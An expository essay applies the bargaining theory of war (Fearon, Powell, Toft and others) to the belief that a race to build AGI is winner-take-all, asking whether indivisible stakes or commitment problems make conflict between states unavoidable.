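# Indivisible stakes and commitment problems in an AI race

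## Why costly conflict between rational states needs explaining

Fighting destroys things, so two governments that foresee the destruction could both gain by settling beforehand, however much they dislike each other. If they fight anyway, the size of the prize cannot be the whole reason. Political scientists have developed this idea for decades as the bargaining theory of war. Their results give some reason to doubt that a deal is impossible when two states each believe that the first to build artificial general intelligence takes everything. The argument that it is impossible is that the prize cannot be divided, so each side must race, and a side that falls behind must consider using force.

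Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human or human organisation. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its preferred outcomes on all rivals and keep doing so. Definitions of AGI differ slightly. *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, 2026) requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires performance at least as good as that of the most competent humans. This difference does not affect the bargaining argument. The supposed route from AGI to dominance matters more. On this account, AI systems help to build better AI systems, progress becomes self-reinforcing, and one country reaches superintelligence before anyone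 else can catch up.

Many people believe some version of the claim that the AI race is winner-take-all, meaning that whoever finishes first gets all or nearly all of the value. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and recall that in 2024 a US government commission on China called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A LawAI commentary reports, and disputes, the common portrayal in which the winner will "rule the world". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds the belief into its formal model by assuming that the side that comes second receives a payoff of about zero. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are among those who doubt that AGI would confer so much. But the belief can do damage even if it is false because, as Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps,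 Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, stability depends on what decision-makers expect of the technology, whatever its real state.

"Conflict" here includes sabotage and assassination as well as war. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to a rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes escalating acts of sabotage, from cyberattacks and the poisoning of a rival's models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states already have the means and the motive to threaten one another's AI projects in this way, and they hope that the threat alone will deter. Kreps and colleagues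 add assassination, and note that an attacker might keep many of these acts secret, unlike a large missile or air strike.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they think the risk would rise if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. According to a machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), CNAS has suggested such strikes to keep China from reaching AGI first, but so short a summary is weak evidence of what the think tank actually recommended. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Iran's campaign of economic pressure on its neighbours had exposed how vulnerable data centres are, though that war has nothing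 to do with AGI. The theory requires little more than that attacks be costly to the attacker and may fail, which is true of all these forms of attack.

### The bargaining range

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put the puzzle in the form students still learn. He argued that the usual explanations of war are incomplete because they give reasons why a government might find fighting attractive, but not why the two governments could not find an agreement they would both prefer. He used a very small model to show that such an agreement exists.

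Suppose two states, A and B, want the same good. Each possible settlement is a point x on a line from 0 to 1, where x is A's share of the good and B gets the rest. If the good is territory and x is 0.6, A gets six tenths of the land and B gets four tenths.

Now suppose they fight. A wins with probability p, B wins with probability 1 − p, and the winner takes the whole good. Fighting costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both above zero and both in the same units as the good. War in this picture is a costly lottery: each side wins with some probability, and fighting destroys value. For a state that cares only about averages (economists call it risk-neutral), the lottery is worth

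- to A: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − cA, which is p − cA;
- to B: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − cB, which is 1 − p − cB.

A prefers a settlement x to fighting if x is greater than p − cA. B would keep 1 − x, and prefers that to fighting if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, that is, if x is less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any peaceful settlement between p − cA and p + cB to fighting, and these settlements make up the bargaining range.

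The width of the range is cA + cB, the total cost of the fight, because p cancels when one end is subtracted from the other. A shift in the balance of power therefore moves the range along the line without changing its width, at least until the range reaches an end of the line. If p + cB is greater than 1, B is so weak, or would suffer so much from fighting, that it would rather give up the whole good than fight. Because both costs are above zero, there is always a range.

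In Fearon's illustration, two players can divide $100 if they agree on a split. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each, and neither should accept less than that in a bargain. In whole dollars, every split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both players better off than fighting. Together they can expect only $60 from fighting, $40 less than from agreeing. That $40 equals the width of the bargaining range, which runs from $30 to $70 for each player.

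A deal is still possible when the odds change, though its terms will differ. If A has a 70 per cent chance of winning, fighting is worth $50 to A and $10 to B, so they can settle on anything that gives A between $50 and $90. B does badly because it is the weaker party, but it still does better than it would by fighting.

The model shows that acceptable settlements exist, but they need not be fair, and which one the parties reach depends on how they bargain. *Bargaining Model of War*, a set of lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, works through the case in which A makes one demand and B can only accept it or fight. At even odds, A demands about $70 of the $100, which is nearly everything B would concede, and B accepts the remaining $30 because fighting would bring it no more.

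### What the model rules out

The $100 game shows why a popular explanation for war, that both sides expected to gain by it, is inadequate. Each player expects to gain $30 by fighting, but they should still settle. A war from which both sides expect to gain is still wasteful, because they could have agreed to the same result, or to the average of the possible results, without the losses of fighting. Fearon therefore gives little weight to the usual distinction between wars that leaders wanted and wars they stumbled into, since an earlier agreement would have avoided the losses in both.

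He is equally critical of the argument from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could punish aggression. Anarchy explains why nothing stops a government from attacking, but not why a government would fight for what it could have got through negotiation with smaller losses.

One might expect the argument to break down when the stakes become enormous, as they do if the prize is dominance over everyone else. It bends. Fearon's cA and cB measure the cost of fighting relative to what the winner gains, so a bigger prize makes them smaller. Raise the pot in the example from $100 to $10,000 and leave the price of fighting at $20 a head. At even odds each player now expects $4,980 from the fight, and the acceptable splits give A anything between $4,980 and $5,020. The range is still $40 wide, but it has shrunk from four tenths of the pot to four thousandths. If the parties can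 cut the good finely enough, a deal remains. If they can cut it only into large pieces, they may have no piece that fits. (A war between nuclear powers would not cost $20, of course, and high costs push the other way.)

The result rests on three assumptions, which Fearon thought fairly weak. First, the states must recognise that there is some true probability of victory, even if neither knows its exact value. Second, they must not love risk, meaning that they do not prefer an even chance of all or nothing to half the good for certain. Most leaders want to keep their territory and power, and Fearon could suggest only Hitler as a possible exception. Leaders who dislike risk will accept more settlements than the formula gives, so some deal would exist even if fighting were free. Third, the good must be divisible, so that some feasible settlement falls inside the range.

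### Three reasons why bargaining might fail

If a better deal than war always exists under these assumptions, we need to explain why rational governments fail to find it or agree to it. Fearon discusses three possible explanations.

One explanation is private information. Each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to hide or exaggerate them. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. In the $100 game, a player sure of victory expects $80 from fighting and a player who sees even odds expects $30. Those add up to $110, so no division of $100 can satisfy both. The Japanese knew much that the Russians did not about Russian weaknesses in the region and the quality of Japan's reformed army. But the Russians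 would have had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made it harder to win that way.

Another explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to fighting fails because at least one would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even between governments that know everything about each other. In 1914 Germany's leaders saw Russian military power growing and feared that Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, which could threaten the stability of Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint so that Germany would have no reason to attack while Russia was still relatively weak. But a stronger Russia would have had a strong incentive to break that promise, and nobody could have enforced it. Fearon judges that the promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.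 This problem gives the declining side a motive for preventive attack, the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The declining side may have this motive even if it doesn't expect an invasion, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the balance has shifted. The motive made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not claim that it caused the First World War on its own.

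The remaining possible explanation is an indivisible stake, a disputed good that the parties can allocate in only a few ways, typically all to one side or all to the other. Fearon's example is the dispute over which prince should take the throne of Spain, which set off the Franco-Prussian War. In the $100 game, an indivisible stake means that the full $100 must go to either A or B. At even odds, the player left with nothing can expect $30 from a fight and so will not accept. The bargaining range still runs from $30 to $70, but neither possible settlement lies inside it.

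An indivisible stake endangers peace when both sides have a decent chance of winning it, or think they have. If A has a 90 per cent chance of victory, B would lose $10 on average by fighting, so it does better to let A have the whole $100. The claim in the MIT OpenCourseWare slides that war results whenever the stake is indivisible and worth more than the bargaining range is therefore slightly too strong.

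The belief that the first state to build AGI takes everything implies that the stakes are indivisible. One state would get everything and the other nothing, so a state with a fair chance of winning has no obvious reason to settle for nothing. But this third explanation is disputed. Fearon found it less convincing than the other two, and in 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell argued that it is really a commitment problem.

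## What makes a stake indivisible

A stake is indivisible when the parties can allocate it in only a few ways. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains that indivisibility is dangerous only when none of the available allocations satisfies everyone.

In the extreme case, A's share x can be only 0 or 1. A will accept 0 only if it expects to gain nothing from a fight, so p − cA must be zero or less. B will accept an x of 1 only if it too expects to gain nothing from a fight, so p + cB must be 1 or more. If p is between cA and 1 − cB, neither condition holds, and the bargaining range from p − cA to p + cB contains neither of the two possible allocations. In the $100 game, where fighting costs each player $20, this happens whenever A's chance of winning is between 20 and 80 per cent.

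Costlier fighting shrinks this zone. At $40 each it runs only from 40 to 60 per cent, and at $50 each it disappears, because even two evenly matched players would then gain nothing by fighting. (They may still quarrel over which of them should give way.)

Many stakes fall between all-or-nothing and perfectly divisible. Suppose the players can divide the $100 only into thirds, and each has an even chance of winning a fight. If fighting costs each player $20, both prefer a settlement that gives each of them between $30 and $70, so they can split the money $33 to $67. If fighting costs each only $10, the range narrows to between $40 and $60, and no division into thirds fits. Some allocation will fit as long as the gap between neighbouring allocations is smaller than cA + cB, the combined cost of the fight. Whether a stake is too lumpy to share therefore depends partly on how much the parties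 would lose by fighting over it.

A stake can also be physically easy to divide but worthless once divided. Toft (2001), in *Indivisible Territory and Ethnic War*, recalls King Solomon, who proposed settling a dispute over a child by cutting the child in half. A homeland can also be partitioned, but half may be of no use to anyone. A state that sees a disputed good this way would prefer a 50% chance of getting the whole to a guaranteed half, which violates Fearon's assumption that states are not risk-seeking. Political scientists disagree mostly about stakes like these, where the obstacle is what people think a part is worth.

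### Rivalry, races, irreversible losses and rank

People often call a stake indivisible when they mean something else, such as that it is rival, so one party's use of it prevents another's. A barrel of oil is rival because nobody can burn it twice, but its owners can still divide it by the litre. Most things that states fight over are rival, because states have little reason to fight over something they can all use.

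A winner-take-all contest can have a divisible prize. In a patent race, the first inventor may get the whole patent and the runner-up nothing, but the income from the patent is money, and the two could have agreed beforehand to split it. The belief that the first state to build AGI takes everything is a belief about this kind of contest. Even if it is correct, the stake is indivisible only if the rivals also have no way to agree, before or after the race ends, to share the winnings.

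A stake can be divisible even if its loss is irreversible. Two countries may share an ancient aquifer that rain no longer refills. The water they pump out will not be replaced, but they can still agree on how much each may pump. Irreversibility does make a bad bargain more frightening, because the losing side cannot later recover what it gave away.

A stake comes closest to being indivisible when people value it for putting them ahead of others. If two cities each want the tallest tower in the world, adding fifty metres to both towers helps neither, and only one city can hold the title at a time. But the cities could still take turns, or one could pay the other to stop building.

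### Why Fearon thought indivisible stakes rare

Fearon doubted that many international disputes involve a truly indivisible stake. States usually argue over several issues at once, which allows many possible settlements. When a single object must go to one side, the other side can accept compensation.

If A and B have even odds of winning an indivisible object worth $100, and fighting costs each of them $20, each expects to gain $30 from a fight. Both do better than that if A takes the object and pays B between $30 and $70. The side payment restores the bargaining range that indivisibility had eliminated. A concession on another issue also works if B values it enough.

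States have made such trades. Before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned land. In the nineteenth century the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war. Such deals could involve both money and the threat of force. Military threats raised in the US Senate apparently made Napoleon keener to sell Louisiana, which fits the bargaining model, since a seller who might lose the land anyway should accept a lower price.

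Parties can also create intermediate settlements by taking turns or drawing lots. Powell builds a general argument on drawing lots. Fearon considers taking turns in the case of the Spanish throne, where the rival candidates could in principle have alternated, with three years for one house and one year for the other. He supposes that nobody thought of proposing this, and that alternating kings would have broken so many conventions that no government could have made it work at home.

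Fearon concludes from the example that domestic politics, not the nature of the throne, stood in the way of dividing it. He thinks the same is true of much modern territory. Leaders in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries could not trade provinces as easily as their predecessors had, partly because nationalism had made such trades politically damaging at home, and he contrasts the Congress of Vienna with the negotiations after the First World War. Fearon also cites the political scientist James Morrow, who suggests another possible obstacle, that states often fail to link issues because of private information.

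Side payments do not always prevent war over an indivisible stake. *Issue Indivisibility*, a Game Theory 101 teaching page, therefore goes too far in claiming that indivisibility explains war in theory but not in practice, because states can make such payments. McKinley's interest in buying Cuba did not prevent the war of 1898. Cuba, like Louisiana and Alaska, was also a distant possession of the state that was asked to sell, and a sale is harder to arrange for a place that people regard as holy or as home.

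### Holy places

Hassner (2021), in *What Is Sacred Space*, writes that sacred space and violence "go hand in hand", and measures the violence in hundreds and thousands of lives. Hassner holds that a place's sanctity is permanent once believers have identified a divine presence there. Believers tend to see such places as inherently indivisible, and according to Powell's summary of Hassner's work, a long dispute can make other territory look indivisible too. If that is right, delay reduces the number of settlements the parties would accept, an effect the basic model leaves out.

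The Temple Mount in Jerusalem, for example, is also the site of the al-Aqsa mosque. Breger (2021) reports that many people on both sides believe a party without absolute sovereignty there has nothing. Some believers feel that the ground loses its sacredness if the other side even sets foot on it. For them, nine-tenths of the site may be worth nothing, because the other side's presence in the remaining tenth spoils the rest.

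In *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, the anthropologist Sosis accepts much of this for shrines and cemeteries, which have clear boundaries, but not for sacred land. Believers have an abstract idea of the land that must stay whole. This idea may bear little resemblance to the disputed terrain, so a government can sometimes give up terrain without compromising the idea. From 1972, successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, but Israel transferred governance of Gaza to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and dismantled the settlements there in 2005. Religious rules can also be flexible. During the first Gulf War, Saudi Arabia reluctantly admitted Jewish American soldiers, even though their presence would defile the land under its own laws. The soldiers wore dog tags marked "Protestant B".

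The 2005 withdrawal was one government's decision, so it is better evidence that a state can give up sacred land than that two parties can agree on how to divide it. But it shows that public declarations of eternal unity are poor predictors of what a government will eventually do.

### How a claim becomes indivisible

*Uncommon Ground* (Goddard 2006) argues that territory becomes indivisible through the arguments political leaders use to justify their demands. Leaders pick arguments that will win support and strengthen their hand in negotiations. Some of these also make sense to people on the other side, which builds ties between the two coalitions and lets each recognise that the other has a legitimate claim. Others appeal only to the speaker's own supporters. Leaders who rely on those can end up unable to concede that the rival's demand has any merit, even though they never meant to rule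 out a compromise. Goddard concludes that Ulster became indivisible through the struggle for support over Ireland's right to rule itself, and that this was not inevitable.

This fits Fearon's view that the obstacle is usually domestic, and adds an account of how it arises. It also suggests that a government that justifies its AI programme to voters by saying only one country can win the race may find it hard to defend a shared outcome later, even if the technology would allow one.

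People made the stake indivisible and could presumably undo that. Toft, in a passage that Sosis quotes, sees no good reason to think this helps unless constructed beliefs are relatively easy to change. A negotiator who faces such a stake next week has to treat its indivisibility as a fact.

### Homelands and the Chechen war

Toft's own theory concerns wars between a state and an ethnic minority inside it. War is likely if the minority demands independence for the territory it occupies and the state regards that territory as indivisible. The minority sees its homeland as part of its identity and as protection for its language, culture and faith, so it does not treat the land as something to trade. The state regards the territory as indivisible because it fears that letting one region go will encourage others to demand independence, until the country breaks up.

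Russia faced separatist challenges from both Tatarstan and Chechnya in the early 1990s. Tatars made up 48.5 per cent of Tatarstan's population, and about two thirds of all Tatars lived elsewhere. Tatarstan's leader bargained with Russia over taxes and oil, and the two governments signed a treaty in February 1994. Chechens were a majority in Chechnya, about 715,000 of just over a million people. They had repeatedly fought Russian rule. Soviet leaders had deported Chechens in 1944, and more than a quarter of those deported died. Chechnya declared independence in 1991, and Russian troops entered at the end of 1994.

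Chechnya produced less than one per cent of Russia's industrial output and was a drain on the budget, while Tatarstan was rich, so the value of the land does not explain the difference. Yeltsin wrote in his memoirs that the loss of a piece of Russia "would be the beginning of the collapse of the country". This is strong evidence that Moscow thought it could not let Chechnya go, but his reason concerns what other regions would demand next and has little to do with Chechnya itself. By 2001 Toft thought that Russia faced no other viable independence movement and would do best to grant Chechnya independence, which implies that the territory could stop being indivisible once the fear that other regions would follow had faded.

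Toft also tested the theory on data from the Minorities at Risk project, which scores ethnic rebellion from 0 (none reported) to 7 (protracted civil war). The first test used the highest score each of 207 groups reached between 1985 and 1998. Groups that lived almost entirely in one region and made up at least half of its population averaged 2.78. Those concentrated in one region but in a minority there averaged about 1.2, dispersed groups about 0.7 and urban groups about 0.3. In a second test, on 237 groups, those living in what they saw as their homeland scored about 0.9 points higher than others, after allowing for settlement pattern and several other factors. Violence was slightly lower in regions with valuable resources than in poor ones, though this result was weak.

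A group that forms a regional majority may care more about its land, but it can also raise more fighters, as Toft points out, and the regressions don't separate the two. They also don't measure whether anybody regarded the land as indivisible. The variable meant to capture a state's fear of precedent was whether the state contained three or more concentrated ethnic groups. It had no detectable effect, but 91 per cent of the groups in the data lived in such states, so the test had little chance of finding one.

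Toft answers the argument that side payments can make any stake divisible by pointing out that Algerians, North Vietnamese, Bengalis, Palestinians and Chechens were all offered such payments and refused them. Anyone who makes that argument must still explain why some people accept payment and others refuse it.

### What happens when someone offers money

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied that puzzle through experiments inside opinion surveys in the West Bank and Gaza. They questioned 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues at stake. The researchers called those who rejected any trade-off, however great the benefit to their own people, moral absolutists.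 They made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and about 80 per cent of the refugees.

Each participant read one randomly chosen version of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version required a painful concession. Settlers, for instance, read that Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank in a treaty creating two states. The second version added a material benefit. For settlers, this was a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. For students asked to give up Palestinian sovereignty over East Jerusalem, it was $1,000 a year from Israel to each Palestinian family for ten years. Some deals offered a life free of violence instead of money. The third version had no such benefit, but the other side also gave up something it held sacred. In the settlers' deal, the Palestinians renounced their claim to a right of return.

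The added benefit reduced opposition among participants who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. The pattern appeared in all three populations.

Suppose, in a variation on the $100 game, that B is offered $40 to yield the whole sum. Fighting is worth only $30 to B, so B would normally accept. But if the offer insults B, and B would pay $50 to avoid the insult, the deal is worth minus $10 to B and B prefers to fight. A larger payment would solve the problem only if the insult did not grow with the payment. Ginges and colleagues expected stronger incentives to cause more outrage, but they compared each deal with and without a benefit and did not vary the size of the benefit within a deal. Their experiments therefore show that a side payment can backfire, but not whether a larger one backfires more.

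The symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. When Israel made one, the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, intense support for a violent response fell to about a quarter of its former level. The concessions did not seem to make participants more confident that the deal would succeed, so the effect probably did not come from greater trust in the other side's promises. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a sacred stake has infinite value, because people who would not sell it were more willing to give it up if the other side took a comparable loss.

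Survey answers are limited evidence about war. The deals were hypothetical, nobody had to act on an answer, and the questions on violence were partly about what participants expected their own community to support. The participants were also ordinary people, who do not negotiate treaties.

*Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) describes how 14 leaders in Syria, Palestine and Israel responded to similar trade-offs. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return. When the interviewers added substantial American aid to the offer, he replied, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an apology would be important but only a beginning, because people had lost houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said he would consider a two-state solution if the main Palestinian factions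 recognised the right of the Jewish people to a state, but he also wanted changes to textbooks and a border that kept the airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

For these leaders, a symbolic concession made it possible to discuss material issues but could not replace that discussion. Israel had itself taken this position after 1948, when it insisted, despite its desperate need for money, that Germany publicly declare its contrition before any discussion of payment. The order of the offers may matter as much as their size.

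Such refusals may be bluffs. A leader who hopes for better terms has good reason to say that the matter is not for sale, and the bargaining theory of war predicts such bluffs. Atran and colleagues note that their interviewees said nothing off the record that contradicted their public answers, which is evidence against a simple bluff but does not rule one out.

A stake doesn't have to begin as a religious matter. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as reporting that offers of money also backfired over Iran's right to a nuclear capability, which had no clear religious meaning at first. An advanced technology can evidently become sacred. If AGI became sacred in some country, offering that country money to stop or to accept second place might harden its position.

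### Do such disputes end in agreement?

If attachments to homelands and holy sites left only two possible outcomes, states should have trouble reaching agreements about these places. Hensel and Mitchell (2005) tested this in *Issue indivisibility and territorial claims*, using 191 territorial claims in the Americas and Western Europe between 1816 and 2001. They expected claims to produce more fighting and fewer peaceful settlements the more the states valued the territory for intangible reasons, such as identity, historical possession or a sacred site.

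As believers in indivisibility expected, claims with high intangible value were significantly more likely to lead to militarised disputes and wars. Yet states were also much more likely to reach peaceful agreements over these territories, which surprised the researchers. Perhaps governments pay more attention to land that their people care about, and so both fight and negotiate over it more. Strong attachment to a territory did not prevent states from finding terms. The result may not hold for the worst cases, because the sample leaves out the Middle East, Kashmir and the Caucasus, where believers in indivisibility find many of their best examples.

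## The argument that indivisibility is a commitment problem

Hensel and Mitchell found that governments often agree on terms even over land their people hold dear. Their data don't show whether acceptable terms exist when a stake really can go to only one side. Powell argues that they do, so indivisible stakes are not even the rare exception that Fearon allowed. In his view, the two sides fail to settle because they cannot bind themselves to keep such terms.

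### Replacing the war with a draw

Suppose A and B both want a territory that nobody can divide. Powell begins by treating war as a way of deciding who gets it. War is inefficient because it destroys part of the territory's value, but it gives each side a definite chance of winning. A wins with probability p, as before, but Powell writes the losses from fighting as a share d of the territory's value instead of as the separate amounts cA and cB. The winner gets 1 − d and the loser gets nothing, so on average war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

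Suppose they draw lots instead, with the same odds as the war. A gets the whole territory with probability p, and B gets it with probability 1 − p. The draw destroys nothing, so it is worth p to A and 1 − p to B. By avoiding the war, A gains pd and B gains (1 − p)d. Both gains are positive as long as war destroys something and each side has some chance of winning.

If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, and the draw is worth 0.5 to each. In the $100 game, the fight is worth $30 to each side and the coin toss $50. The territory stays whole because A and B divide the chance of getting it.

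The odds of the draw need not match those of the war. Let r be A's chance in the draw. A prefers the draw if r is greater than p(1 − d). B prefers it if 1 − r is greater than (1 − p)(1 − d), that is, if r is less than p(1 − d) + d. In the example, both sides prefer any draw that gives A a chance between 0.4 and 0.6 to fighting. The width of this range is d, the share of the prize that the war would destroy. This is Fearon's bargaining range, with chances of getting the prize in place of shares of it.

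### How lotteries fill the gaps

The idea of settling an indivisible stake by lottery predates the literature on war. The mathematician John Nash used it in his 1950 paper on bargaining, where he let the parties agree on probabilities as well as outcomes. An all-or-nothing stake allows only two pairs of payoffs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), with A's payoff listed first. If A wins a lottery with probability r, the expected payoffs are (r, 1 − r). As r goes from 0 to 1, these payoffs trace the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), filling the gap between them.

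A lottery need not put the whole stake at risk. In the earlier example, the players could divide $100 only into thirds, and no division was acceptable to both when fighting cost each of them $10. They can toss a coin to decide who gets two thirds and who gets one third. Each then expects $50, which is inside their bargaining range, and is sure of at least a third. Players who dislike risk should prefer this to tossing for the whole sum. A lottery only has to choose between neighbouring allocations, so the players risk little when the gaps between allocations are small.

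Fearon knew that states could draw lots for an indivisible stake, and Powell credits Fearon's brief discussion of this, along with later work by R. Harrison Wagner, as a source of his own argument. Fearon even wrote in his abstract that "essentially just two mechanisms", neither of them indivisibility, could resolve the puzzle of war. He treated drawing lots, like side payments, as one of several practical reasons to expect that indivisible stakes seldom cause wars. Powell goes further and argues that because states can draw lots, an acceptable agreement always exists, so indivisibility alone cannot explain why they fail to agree.

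### Any costly way of settling a dispute

The argument applies beyond the simple war in the example. Powell lets A and B settle their dispute through any contest, G, that both understand fully, so that they agree on how it is likely to go. G might involve threats, offers, sieges and several rounds of fighting, but only its likely outcomes matter. Let pA be the probability that it ends in A's favour and pB the probability that it ends in B's. Let dA be the average share of the prize that the contest destroys when A wins, and dB the average share it destroys when B wins. The contest is then worth pA(1 − dA) to A and pB(1 − dB) to B.

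A draw that gives A the prize with probability pA and B the prize with probability pB is worth pA to A and pB to B. If dA and dB are both above zero, each side that has a chance of winning prefers the draw.

A race to build AGI fits this description if the rivals agree on their chances, although Powell did not have such races in mind. Suppose A is ahead and has a 60 per cent chance of finishing first. If A wins, it wins fairly comfortably and the race consumes a tenth of the prize. If B wins, it wins only after a reckless sprint that consumes half. The race is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 to A and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B. Drawing lots at the same odds would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. B gains more from the draw, but A gains too, so even the leader has a reason to bargain.

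Powell compares the draw with binding arbitration. Two firms in a contract dispute can go to court, which is slow and expensive, or ask an arbitrator to decide. If each firm has roughly the same chance of winning in arbitration as in court, both do better with arbitration, even though one of them will lose. But this holds only if the decision is final. If the losing firm can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway, arbitration doesn't save either firm the time and expense of a court case.

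### What the reduction means

The claim that indivisibility reduces to a commitment problem means that there is an agreement both sides prefer to fighting, and that only their inability to bind themselves to it prevents it. The claim does not imply that they can achieve this agreement in practice. In the example, the side that loses the draw has nothing and could still expect 0.4 from a war, so it may well refuse to hand over the prize.

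Powell puts war with a first-strike advantage in the same class as war over an indivisible stake. With such an advantage, there can be divisions that both states prefer to war but none that both would keep. Suppose that A and B can divide a good however they like and are evenly matched, but whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65, and fighting destroys a fifth of the good. A state that strikes first can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, and a state that waits and is attacked can expect 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28. If A strikes first, a division of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B would have been better for both, and the reverse division would have been better if B did. Yet every division leaves at least one side better off striking first, because each needs at least 0.52 to resist the temptation, and together they would need 1.04, which is more than the whole good. Fearon calls the set of divisions that give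 neither side a reason to strike first the "de facto" bargaining range, which can be empty when the ordinary one is not.

Powell's claim that a deal "always exists" may therefore be less reassuring than it sounds. In his account, the difficulty is getting both sides to keep the bargain, not dividing the stake. People who believe that a stake is indivisible will look for a way to divide it, or give up, while those who accept Powell's reduction will ask what could hold the loser, or the winner, to the deal.

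### States that like risk

Fearon had assumed that states do not love risk, because states that did might reject every peaceful division in favour of a gamble. Suppose both sides attach to any amount x a value of x squared, so that half the good has only a quarter of the value of the whole. The good is divisible, each side is equally likely to win a war, and war destroys a fifth of the good. The winner keeps 0.8, which has a value of 0.64, so war has an expected value of 0.32 for each side. To match that with a certain share, each would need about 0.57 of the good. Together they would need about 1.13, which is more than the whole good.

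Powell answers that risk-seeking states can gamble without fighting. A coin toss for the whole good is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to each state, well above the 0.32 it can expect from war. He calls this the equivalent costless lottery. He credits Fearon with pointing out in private correspondence that the argument extends to risk-seeking states, so the two agreed more than their published positions suggest.

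The reply works for any attitude to risk because the draw and the war offer the same chance of winning, and the winner of the draw gets more. Whether a state dislikes gambles or enjoys them, it prefers the one with the bigger prize. A risk-seeking state may have good reason to fear that the loser will not honor the result, but its taste for risk gives it no reason to prefer war to the draw.

### Sides that disagree about the odds

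The draw must match the odds of the war, so the two sides have to agree roughly on those odds. Suppose each believes it would win with probability 0.7, and d is again 0.2. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting. No draw can give both sides at least that, because their chances would have to add up to at least 1.12. Their disagreement about the odds of the war rules out an acceptable draw, even though they would agree on the odds of the draw itself.

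Both sides can be somewhat optimistic about winning and still prefer some draw to war. If A puts its own chance of victory at a and B puts its own at b, a draw acceptable to both exists as long as (a + b)(1 − d) is less than 1. With d at 0.2, the two estimates can add up to almost 1.25, so each side can put its own chance at 62 per cent. This limit rises as war becomes more destructive.

Uncertainty on one side can have the same effect as optimism on both. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) gives an example in which A is either strong, and wins a war three times in four, or weak, and wins one time in four. A knows which it is, but B thinks the two equally likely. Suppose a war costs each side 0.05. A strong A will not accept less than a 70 per cent chance in a draw, but if B offers that, a weak A will claim to be strong and take it. B would then have a 30 per cent chance,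 which is worse than fighting, because B's average chance of winning a war is one half, worth 0.45 after costs. B can do better still by offering A a chance just above 20 per cent. A weak A accepts and a strong one fights, so B's average payoff is about 0.5 and there is a war half the time.

Powell concedes that disagreements like these cause wars. His argument applies to contests in which both sides have the same information and so, he assumes, put the same probability on each result. If someone defends indivisibility by appealing to differing beliefs, he can reasonably answer that such beliefs can prevent agreement whether or not the good can be divided. Two states that each expect 0.56 from a war cannot split a pile of gold in a way that satisfies both, either. Fearon had already listed private information as a separate explanation.

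Powell also has historical reasons for setting private information aside. Each side learns about the other by fighting, so a war that began with a disagreement about the odds ought to end once the disagreement has gone. But many wars continue long after that point. Powell reports that of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, and by then the fighters usually know each other's strength and tactics well. Learning can also make war more likely. In 1938 Britain was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, it became steadily more certain that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote to the Prime Minister that "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

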